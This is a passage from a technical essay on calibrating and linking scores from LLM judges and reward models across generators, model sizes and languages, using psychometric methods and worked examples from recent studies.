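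A judge's severity also depends on its instructions, so an estimate applies only to the judge and instructions it was made with. Rewording the instructions hardly changed how the judges ranked by severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones shifted some judges' severity by as much as 0.8 of a standard deviation.

### Graded-response models and the case for equal slopes

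The many-facet Rasch model assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to quality. The graded-response model drops this assumption. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to test whether a judge's marks survive trivial changes to its instructions. The probability that answer $n$ gets at least a mark of $k$ under wording $p$ is

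$$P(Y_{pn}\ge k)=\sigma\big(a_p(\theta_n-\beta_{pk})\big).$$

The slope $a_p$ is how sharply the marks change with quality, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of getting a mark of $k$ or more. Choi and colleagues tested seven judges on four wordings of each set of instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They called a judge consistent if the spread of estimated quality within each mark varied by less than 10% between wordings, and reliable if at least 70% of the variance in its estimates reflected differences between answers.

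No judge passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of four qualities of news summaries. All the judges were reliable on images (0.80 to 0.96), but their consistency figures, 16% to 132%, were far over the limit. More detailed instructions and a request to reason first often helped. They cut GPT-4o's variation on the naturalness of dialogue from 28% to 1%.

This reliability doesn't measure leniency towards a generator. All four wordings go to the same judge, so a preference for A's style would appear in all four and the model would count it as quality. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out self-preference. The model can't compare severity between judges either, because the fit for each judge assumes that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge that gave every answer one mark more would have lower thresholds and the same quality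 estimates.

The Rasch model assumes equal slopes, so the difference in log-odds between two answers is $\theta_1-\theta_2$ for every judge and every criterion. With unequal slopes it is $a_p(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, which depends on who is marking. *Rating the Raters* therefore treats invariance across judges and criteria as a requirement. If the data don't fit, the analyst should look for a fault in the judges, the questions or the concept rather than change the model. The disordered thresholds for violence are one such fault, and merging the useless categories may repair it.

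Choi and colleagues reply that equal slopes are too restrictive when some instructions make a judge more sensitive than others. Judges do differ in sensitivity. Two of the ten in the story experiment by Chae and colleagues gave almost everything the same two ratings, but a model with equal slopes treats their ratings as just as informative as the other judges'. The case for separate slopes is even stronger for reward models, because their units differ even when they agree perfectly about quality.

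Free slopes are risky because a scorer's slope is steeper when it agrees with the other scorers, even if they share a bias. If four of five scorers overrate padding and the fifth doesn't, the fit will tend to treat the fifth as insensitive to quality and give it little weight. A Rasch analysis would weight all five equally but might flag the fifth as a poor fit, which could lead an analyst to remove the scorer that was right about padding. An outside anchor is needed to show that the fifth scorer was right.

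In the essay audit, the fit statistics, which should be near 1, were between 0.11 and 0.78, so the marks were more predictable than the model allows. The five marks in each call reflected a shared overall impression, although the model assumes they don't. A strict Rasch analyst would have revised the marking scheme, but Sunkavalli kept the model as a description and checked the severities against plain averages, which ranked the judges in the same order.

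## Calibrating scores against human or verified judgments

An evaluator can use human grades more directly than by anchoring a rater model. Calibration fits a function that turns a score into the expected human or verified judgment, which the evaluator can then use to predict grades for answers that nobody has marked. The function accounts for the scorer's severity and unit, so the evaluator doesn't have to model either.

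### Fitting the function and correcting its average

The evaluator first collects judgments, or labels, for a sample of answers. Higher scores should predict better judgments, so a common choice is isotonic regression, which finds the function with the smallest squared error among those that never decrease. Suppose five labelled answers, in order of increasing reward, have grades of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The second and third grades are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average. The fitted values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which have the same mean as the grades. The function is flat beyond the range of labelled scores, so an answer with a higher reward than any of the five also gets 0.9.

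Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply the function to every answer and then correct the average with labelled residuals. If $n$ answers have scores $s_i$, and $m$ of them also have judgments $y_i$, the estimated average judgment is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(s_i)+\frac1m\sum_{i\in\text{labelled}}\big(y_i-f^{(-i)}(s_i)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the fitted function, and $f^{(-i)}$ is a version fitted without the part of the slice that contains answer $i$. The residuals are computed with $f^{(-i)}$ because isotonic regression preserves the mean, so the residuals of $f$ on its own data always average zero and would not change the estimate. If the predictions for 1,000 answers average 0.70 and the residuals on 100 labelled ones average −0.03, the estimate is 0.67.

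The same residuals provide a test for each generator. For generator $g$, the true average judgment minus the average prediction is exactly the expected residual:

$$E_g[y]-E_g[f(s)]=E_g[y-f(s)].$$

A calibration fitted on one generator's answers therefore gives the right average for another generator if and only if the second generator's expected residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan call this property transport. They recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new generator and testing whether the mean residual differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If it does, the evaluator should refit the calibration with that generator's labels or stop reporting an absolute level for that generator.

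The test can miss a bias large enough to matter. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a test with 100 labels has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.056, but it will usually miss a bias of 0.03, which could be enough to swap two neighbours on a leaderboard. Errors can also cancel to give a mean of zero, for example when predictions are too high for weak answers and too low for strong ones. Checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range would reveal such errors.

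### A cheap judge calibrated to GPT-5

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using five generators. The base generator was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt (its standing instructions), the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality answers. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every answer, as did GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. They treated GPT-5's scores as the truth and used between 5% and 100% of those scores for calibration.

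The table gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained GPT-5's average. It leaves out the unhelpful policy.

| Basis of the interval | Share containing the truth |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, treating the fitted function as exact | 15% to 52% |
| Calibrated scores, with an allowance for error in the function | 70% to 89% |
| Calibrated scores with the residual correction, refitting the function on 2,000 resamples of the prompts | 93% to 99% |

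Raw intervals fail because the cheap judge scores answers at a different level from GPT-5, and adding prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Calibration cut the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023. However, an ordinary standard error computed after calibration (second row) omits uncertainty about the calibration function, which accounted for more than half of the total variance when only 5% of the answers were labelled.

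Rankings improved much less. Raw scores ranked 90.9% of generator pairs correctly and calibrated scores 91.8%, because applying the same increasing function to every generator's scores can do little to change their ranking. Including answer length in the calibration raised the figure to 94.4%. With 5% of the labels and all the prompts, the figure was about 99%, and scoring the five generators cost about $4 instead of $55.

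The mean-residual test passed for the new seed, the changed prompt and the 405B model. It failed for the unhelpful policy, whose mean residual was −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated its answers by almost a third of the scale. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the policy's rank is still safe because its corrected value, about 0.48, is well below the others' 0.75. But a corrected value of 0.48 implies an uncorrected value of 0.79, which would put the policy first. That conflicts with the high ranking accuracy, which suggests that 0.48 is the value before correction.

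This is good evidence that calibration can make a cheap language model reproduce an expensive one's averages. It is weaker evidence about human judgment, because any preference that GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 share is counted as quality. The three generators that passed are all Llama 3 models, and the one that failed was designed to fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often transport fails between ordinary generators from different developers. A smaller test on programming problems had an independent standard, the results of running the code. GPT-4o mini judged its own programs, and the mean residual was −0.065, which is consistent with a judge favouring its own answers.

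Landesberg and Narayan also tried reweighting the base model's old answers by how likely each new policy was to write them, to avoid generating new ones. Even after they stabilized the weights, this put only 47% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing. Evaluators who want to calibrate scores for a new generator will probably need answers from that generator.

### Why a fair scorer can fail the test

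Leniency isn't the only cause of a nonzero mean residual. Suppose a scorer gives every answer its quality plus noise, $s=q+e$, with no offset for any generator. Noise here means whatever in the score is unrelated to quality and varies from answer to answer. Let quality and noise both have a variance of 1 within each generator, and let the two generators' average qualities be 1 and 0. With normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer from generator $g$ with score $s$ is

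$$E[q\mid s,g]=\mu_g+\rho\,(s-\mu_g),\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}=0.5.$$

Kelley's formula applies again, but the noise is now in the reward instead of the human grades. A score of 1 implies a quality of 1.0 if the stronger generator wrote the answer and 0.5 if the weaker one did. The estimates differ because a score of 1 is average for the stronger generator but above average for the weaker one, and part of that excess is usually noise.

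Fitting a calibration on the weaker generator's answers gives $f(s)=0.5s$. For the stronger generator, this function predicts an average quality of 0.5 when the true average is 1.0, so the mean residual is +0.5 even though the scorer is fair. Fitting one function to an equal mixture of both generators' answers reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The predicted averages are then about 0.78 for the stronger generator and 0.22 for the weaker one, a gap of 0.56 instead of the true 1.0.

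Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, derives the general result for psychological tests. If a test measures two groups without bias, group A's average exceeds group B's by $d$, and the reliabilities are $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$, then two people with the same score differ in expected ability by

$$d\,(1-\rho_A)+(\rho_A-\rho_B)\,C,$$

where $C$ is the distance of the score from group B's average, converted to the ability scale. In the example, $d=1$ and both reliabilities are 0.5, so the difference is 0.5 at every score. It can be much smaller in practice. Sočan reanalysed a questionnaire on resilience, on which people with more education averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher and the two reliabilities were 0.79 and 0.84. At the less educated group's average score, the difference in expected resilience was only 0.07 standard deviations.

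Scores can be fair across generators in two senses. Equal measurement means that two answers of equal quality have the same expected score, whoever wrote them, and a DIF analysis tests for this. Equal prediction means that two answers with equal scores have the same expected quality. Sočan cites a 1995 theorem by the psychometrician Roger Millsap showing that both can hold at once only under restricted conditions. If measurement is equal and the scores contain noise, equal prediction requires the generators to have the same average quality and score reliability. Generators that differ in quality, which are the ones worth comparing, don't meet that condition. Testers can examine both properties on the same data, as *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) does for demographic groups.

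The mean residual therefore mixes leniency with an effect of noise, and the two can cancel. In the running example, A's answers are better than B's by $d=0.4$ and get an extra $b=0.6$. If the calibration comes from B's answers, A's mean residual is

$$(1-\rho)\,d-\rho\,b.$$

With a reliability of 0.5, the residual is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With a reliability of 0.4, it is exactly zero, so A passes the test although the reward model favours it by 0.6. The pass is correct because the calibrated average for A is right, but it holds only for this version of A. If the next version is better by another 0.4 and the leniency stays the same, the residual rises to +0.24, and the old calibration underrates the new version.

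An evaluator could remove the noise effect by fitting a separate function for each generator. This is the best way to predict averages, but identical replies of "Paris" from A and B would get different values, because each function is based on its generator's record. An evaluator using these values to choose between individual answers would be rewarding the generator's past performance as well as the answer's content.

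### Correcting for a judge's error rates

When the judgment is simply right or wrong, evaluators can use an older method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It needs two error rates: the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a generator's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge passes a share $p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$ of its answers. Solving for $\theta$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the misclassification correction:

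$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction because it doesn't depend on how many answers were correct in the labelled slice. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the evaluator labels answers from a generator that is right half the time. The table shows what happens when the evaluator moves on to a generator that is right 80% of the time.

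| | Labelled generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Answers the judge passes | 60% | 78% |
| Passed answers that are correct | 75% | 92% |
| Rejected answers that are correct | 12.5% | 36% |
| Estimate from calibration on the labelled generator | 50% | 61% |
| Estimate from the error rates | 50% | 80% |

The judge has the same error rates on both generators, but a pass is more likely to be right when most answers are correct. Calibration reuses the values in the third and fourth rows, which change between generators, so it estimates the new generator's accuracy at 61%. The misclassification correction reuses only the error rates, which stay the same. Calibration assumes equal prediction, while the correction assumes equal measurement. When generators differ in accuracy, these assumptions generally can't both hold, so an evaluator who reuses one set of labels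 can't rely on both.

Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 pairs of answers with Arena votes. They varied the proportion of one outcome among the labelled pairs from 30% to 70% while it stayed at about 51% in the test data. The misclassification correction stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average, while the calibrated estimate was off by up to 0.14 in either direction. When the labelled and test data matched, calibration was more precise, with a typical error of 0.004 against 0.061 for the correction, and intervals nine times narrower. Both methods' intervals contained the truth about as often as they should.

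The correction is less precise because it reduces each score to a pass or a fail and divides by $J=q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than chance. In this comparison $J$ was about 0.41, so dividing by it multiplied every sampling error by 2.4. When Lee and colleagues used the correction to estimate six models' Arena win rates, the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

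At that width, an evaluator might do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than 85% of the time for correcting its marks to beat using the same labels directly, even with unlimited judge marks. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval. Calibration with residuals loses less accuracy when the judge is poor. If the scores are useless, the fitted function is nearly flat, and the estimate is close to the plain average of the labels.

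With very few labelled examples, the correction can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a shop's catalogue. For film recommendations, it had only three labelled examples of items that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Correcting each side of a comparison separately also combines the uncertainty from both corrections. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), this changed the difference between two experimental conditions from 0.113 to 0.032, which was closer to the main rater's 0.070, but the interval ran from −0.146 to 0.197.

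The correction is robust only if the judge makes the same errors on every generator. That can happen on narrow factual questions. In the catalogue study, the judge's net error was −0.041 on items that a Claude model recommended and −0.039 on those from three other generators, even though the judge and Claude have the same developer. (The people who checked the judge could see its verdicts, which may have drawn their labels towards them.)

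*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an experiment in which judges' error rates differed sharply between generators. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and an answer key showed which answers were correct. Gemma 3's accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. Both judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Their $J$ was 0.09 and 0.18 on its answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

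| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Misclassification correction, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Misclassification correction, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| Residual-type correction, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.137 |
| Truth | +0.048 | +0.048 |

Sharing one set of error rates moved the wrong estimate further from the truth, with an interval that was still far from zero. Separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were more than 0.9 wide. The fourth row uses PPI++, which starts from the average of a generator's human labels and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones. It was the only method to get the direction right, but it overstated the lead. Its interval excludes the true value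 with Mistral Large as the judge (0.059 to 0.237) and only just contains it with Gemma 4 31B (0.042 to 0.224).

Fiedler advises reporting $J$ for each generator and the difference between them, which is sensible but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ was small enough to be due to chance, yet using the same error rates for the generators still turned a true gap of 0.003 into −0.089 and −0.057.

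### Calibrated rewards during training

A policy in training is a new generator at every step, so a calibration fitted beforehand has to transport repeatedly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the November 2026 study whose average reward stayed slightly below the true accuracy for a whole training run, tested this on mathematics. Its judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that a final answer is correct without seeing the answer key. A two-parameter logistic function then calibrates that probability:

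$$r=\sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p)+b\big),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers by four other language models, then froze them while training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar predicted probabilities and averaging the gap between each group's average prediction and its share of correct answers. The error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that had the same base model and calibration procedure but took its probability from the model's next word.

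With rewards from the better-calibrated judge, the policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% when the reward was random. The less well-calibrated judge raised it to 75.5%, and the difference between the two judges could be due to chance. The lack of a clear difference isn't surprising, because training subtracted each group's average reward, which cancels any error that shifts all of a problem's rewards by the same amount.

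Calibration failed when the researchers trained only on problems that the policy usually got wrong. The average predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The labelled answers used for calibration were of mixed difficulty, so this looks much like the shift shown in the table for the judge with fixed error rates, but in the opposite direction. The proposed remedy, refitting on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, is untested. All the results come from one training run per reward, on mathematics alone, and the researchers' employer built the judge.

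*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that predict, without running tests, whether a coding agent has fixed a software problem. Two of its early reward models were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with the first model but became unstable and collapsed with the second, whose calibration error was about three times the first's.

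Picking the best attempt depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal poor calibration. Shum and colleagues found this again when they varied the mix of successful and failed attempts in the training data. For one agent, a reward model with a calibration error of 0.299 picked successful attempts 71.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a better-calibrated model with an error of 0.121.

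However, poor calibration may not have caused the collapse, because the second reward model was also worse overall at separating successful from failed attempts. Its chance of scoring a random success above a random failure, the usual measure of separation, was 0.095 lower. Recalibrating the model with a strictly increasing function would fix its probabilities but leave its separation unchanged. If training still collapsed after that, poor separation would be the more likely cause.

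### When labels make linking unnecessary

Unlike equating, prediction is asymmetric and shrinks the spread of scores. If reliability is 0.5 and quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 2.3% of answers exceed 2 in quality, but only 0.2% have a predicted quality above 2. Calibrated scores therefore work for averages, but counting how many pass a high threshold understates the number of excellent answers. An evaluator who needs that number should instead calibrate scores to the probability that an answer's quality exceeds the threshold.

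For comparing averages, prediction has a large advantage over linking because the evaluator doesn't have to link reward models to each other or estimate their leniency. If the evaluator has human grades for a random sample of each generator's answers, the residual correction removes the scorer's average bias towards that generator, whether it comes from leniency or noise. The evaluator can even use different reward models for two generators, because both estimates are in the unit of the human grades.

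The design for A and B described earlier has 2,000 answers from each generator, with human grades for 400 of them. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the 400 grades alone gives each generator's mean a standard error of 0.05. If calibrated scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the grades, the residual correction reduces it to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64}{2000}+\frac{0.36}{400}}\approx0.035,$$

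which would otherwise take about 820 grades. With a correlation of 0.5, the scores are worth only about 100 extra grades. In the better case, the 95% interval for the gap between A and B is about ±0.10 even if the two estimates are independent, narrow enough to establish a true gap of 0.4. Generators that differ by 0.05 would need far more labels.

A few hundred labels per generator are therefore enough when there are few generators, the gaps are moderate and only averages are being compared. The graders must also grade all the generators by the same standard. If different people grade A and B, any difference in their severity becomes part of the measured gap, and the evaluator needs a link between the graders. Linking is still necessary for old scores whose answers no longer exist and for generators that nobody has labelled.

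## Whether a link holds for new generators, larger models and other domains

If nobody has graded a generator's answers, an evaluator has to use a link computed from other generators' answers. This is safe only if the new generator's answers would have given the same link. Testing programmes check this property, called population invariance, by computing the link separately for each group of test-takers and measuring how much the results differ.

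### Measuring how much a link varies

Dorans and Holland introduced the usual index. As *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* quotes them, they were worried that linking methods still run on unsuitable tests and the data rarely give any warning. Let $e_g(x)$ be the converted value of score $x$ under group $g$'s link, $e(x)$ its value under the link for everyone, and $w_g$ the group's share of the examinees. The root-mean-square difference is

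$$\text{RMSD}(x)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,[e_g(x)-e(x)]^2}}{\sigma_Y},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation on the target scale. A summary version, REMSD, averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the root.

Suppose a developer replaces a reward model, and both the old and new models score an archive with equal numbers of answers from generators A, B and C. The new scores have a standard deviation of 1. We take the overall link to be the average of the three generators' links, although testers would compute it from the pooled answers.

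| Old score | A's link | B's link | C's link | Overall link | RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.37 |

At an old score of 2, the three links differ from the overall one by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The mean of the squares is 0.02, so the root mean square difference (RMSD) is 0.14. If a gap of 0.2 would change which generator the developer chooses, the difference that matters is half of that, 0.1. The RMSD is above 0.1 in every row, so the developer can't use one link for all three generators. The links for A and B differ by a constant 0.3, but C's link has a slope of 0.7 instead of 1, so adding a constant can't make it match the others.

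The index can be small even when the overall link is inaccurate for one group. Moses cites Kolen and Brennan's warning that it may mask how much two groups' links differ. If A had written only 5% of the archive, the RMSD at a score of 2 would be 0.07, below the threshold, although the overall link would be wrong for A by almost 0.3. Evaluators should therefore also compare the links for each pair of generators.

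Sampling error is the other difficulty. *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures* (von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen, 2008) compared men's and women's links between two forms of a 40-question licensing exam, with about 5,400 people taking each form. The root mean square difference (RMSD) between these links and the link for the whole group never exceeded 0.05, below the 0.07 at which a difference would matter. But its standard error ran from 0.01 to 0.10, so at most scores the confidence interval included values above 0.07. If the difference between two reward models' scores had a standard deviation of 1 across answers, three generators with 100 answers each would give an RMSD of about 0.08 by chance alone.

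Even a good result applies only to the groups studied. According to Moses, some of the most serious problems with links have come from estimating them in one group and applying them to another. An evaluator can test for this by estimating the link without each generator in turn. At an old score of 2, a link estimated from B and C is off by 0.3 for A, and a link estimated from A and C is off by 0.15 for B. The most relevant test leaves out the newest or strongest generator, since the next one will probably be stronger still.

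### Judges that learned from weaker generators

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when generators improve and the judge stays the same. They grouped generators by the share of olympiad-style mathematics problems each one solved. Generators in the weak group solved 17% to 26%, those in the strong group solved 42% to 50%, and none fell in between. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same generator. A judge got credit only if it picked the right answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, so random choices would score 25%.

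They trained three judge models on answers from one group or the other, using three recipes: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on explanations from GPT-4o, direct preference optimization (DPO), and both together. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions not in the training data.

| Judge and recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
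|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
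| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

All nine judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 3.6 points on average. Judges trained on strong answers did 1.6 points worse on weak ones on average, and one improved. Singh and colleagues take the first drop as evidence that judges don't generalize to newer generators. I think that is only partly right. Without any judge training, the three models behind these judges also did worse on strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so strong generators' answers seem harder to judge whatever the judge was trained on.

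Comparing judges on the same test answers gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of their training data. Judges trained on strong answers beat those trained on weak ones by an average of 4.1 points on strong answers and trailed them by only 1.1 on weak answers. So if a developer can train only one judge, it is better to use the newer, stronger answers. Continuing to train the old judge worked less well. On strong answers, it gained 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and nothing for Ministral, whereas fresh DPO training on strong answers gained between 4.3 and 7.0.

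On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the drop from weak to strong answers was at most 1.8 points. How long a judge stays usable therefore depends on the subject. Both answers in each pair came from the same generator, so none of these figures reflects leniency towards a particular generator.

### Why an offset can't restore lost accuracy

The slope of the link changes when the scorer separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Suppose a scorer gives weak generators' right answers 3 and their wrong answers 1. The share of right answers is then $(\bar s-1)/2$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. A strong generator's mistakes are more plausible, so its wrong answers get 2, while its right answers still get 3. If half of its answers are right, it averages 2.5, and the old link gives an accuracy of 75%.

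Subtracting 0.5 from this generator's scores lowers the estimate to the correct 50%. But if the next version is right 70% of the time, its scores average 2.7 and the corrected link gives 60%, missing half of the improvement. The corrected link is also inaccurate for individual answers, since it converts a right one to 75% and a wrong one to 25%. Fixing this requires a new slope, which has to be estimated from answers at more than one known level of quality.

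Accuracy can also fall because scores become noisier, and calibration then needs a flatter slope.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern similar to the one in this example among language models that check solutions without an answer key. The study used 15 models as both generators and checkers, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As generators got stronger, checkers rejected a much smaller share of their wrong answers but accepted only a slightly larger share of their right ones.

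### Larger models

An experiment that isolates the effect of size would change only the generator's parameter count and keep the model family, training and scorer the same. Zhou and colleagues come fairly close, with several sizes in each of four families, but they order their results by how well each model solves the problems. Ability rises with size in their experiment, and some of the sizes come from different releases.

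One of their comparisons does stay within a family. Keeping only the answers GPT-4o accepted shrank the accuracy gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 by 76%. That fits the idea that a larger model's mistakes are harder to catch. However, the gap would shrink somewhat even if GPT-4o checked both models equally well, because the smaller one has more mistakes to remove.

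*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varies the size of policies trained on rewards from a 4-billion-parameter judge. When the judge answered without reasoning first, each doubling of the policy's size added about 176 Elo points on a separate "gold" rating, enough to win 73% of comparisons with the smaller policy. When the judge reasoned first, each doubling added 119 points, and the larger policies reached their best gold rating earlier in training, so training against the same judge can stop helping a bigger policy sooner. The gold ratings measure how good the policies became, but whether a link holds depends on how far the judge's score departs from the gold rating at each policy size.

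The evidence on scorer size is cleaner. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in the same way and found that accuracy rose steadily with size. Among judges that write out their verdicts, larger ones were also less sensitive to superficial features. Replacing a small scorer with a large one from the same family can therefore change the slope and the offsets.

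*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that behave more like them, even after controlling for accuracy. Weaker models tend to resemble a capable judge less, so as generators grow, their scores may rise both because they are better and because they are more like the judge.

The calibration that Landesberg and Narayan fitted on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model held for a 405-billion-parameter one, but that is only one pair of models, so applying a link fitted on small models to large ones is still extrapolation. Researchers have yet to test this by using one fixed reward model to score answers from about five sizes of one model family, all trained the same way, and collecting blind human grades for those answers. They could then estimate an offset and a slope for each size.

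### Other languages

A link is more likely to hold across domains when they differ only by translation, because the questions are meant to stay the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and gave 103 language models the same 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages. They fitted latent-trait models separately in each language and compared the results.

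Kendall's $W$, the measure of agreement, is 1 if the questions have the same ranking in every language. If the rankings were unrelated, $W$ would average 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven.

| Property of a question | Mathematics | General knowledge, by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Ease of guessing | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

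Difficulty carried over moderately well, and best in science. Discrimination (the slope) hardly carried over, and in the worst subject it agreed no better than chance.

Dhar and colleagues then tested single questions for DIF, using the quarter of questions with the steadiest difficulty as anchors. They found that 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. Rankings of models, which depend on averages over many questions, changed much less. The researchers selected half of the questions by their difficulty in one language, then ranked models by their accuracy on that half in another language. These rankings were close to those from the full test in the second language, with typical correlations of 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for general knowledge.

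These questions were marked right or wrong, without a scorer that could be lenient. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries and their translations into French, Spanish and German. Translating the summaries lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Its calibration error rose from 14.5% to 20.0%, because the confidence its scores implied fell less than its accuracy. A given score difference was therefore a less reliable sign of which summary was better. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy less, to 70.3%.

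The test used one small, early reward model, and machine translation may have changed which summary was better. Still, like the results on questions and on judges, it indicates that the slope is the part of a link least likely to hold in a new setting.

### When two domains share a quality

Two domains share a construct if the same quality explains scores in both, so that the link between them doesn't depend on which generators supplied the data. Correctness in algebra and correctness in geometry probably share one. An evaluator can test whether the link depends on the generators by computing it separately for different groups, such as generators strong on style and generators strong on accuracy, and calculating the RMSD.

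The correlation between generators' scores in the two domains is a quicker check. Moses gives a formula for how much a linear link reduces the typical error in predicting one score from the other, compared with predicting the average for everyone:

$$1-\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

The method produces a link even from two columns of random numbers, but the link's accuracy depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of scores. With a correlation of 0.875, the link halves the error of predicting the average. At 0.5 it does no better than predicting the average, and below 0.5 it does worse.

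Even when scores measure the same construct in two domains, leniency toward a generator may differ between them. In CHARM, the mismatch for a single generator varied widely between kinds of prompt.

Code and stories don't share enough for a link, but people still want one number. Suppose human graders put generator A ahead of generator B by 1.0 in code and behind by 1.5 in stories. A comes out ahead overall if code gets more than 60% of the weight, and B does if it gets less. More scoring can't determine the right weight. A company could reasonably base it on the mix of requests it receives, or on which assistant users say they would rather keep. The total would then reflect that company's traffic or those users' priorities, so the weights should be published with it. The total's meaning can also change over time. Moses notes that a composite keeps its scale only while the correlations between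 its parts stay the same, and those would change if developers started to specialize in code or in prose.

### Links that expire during training

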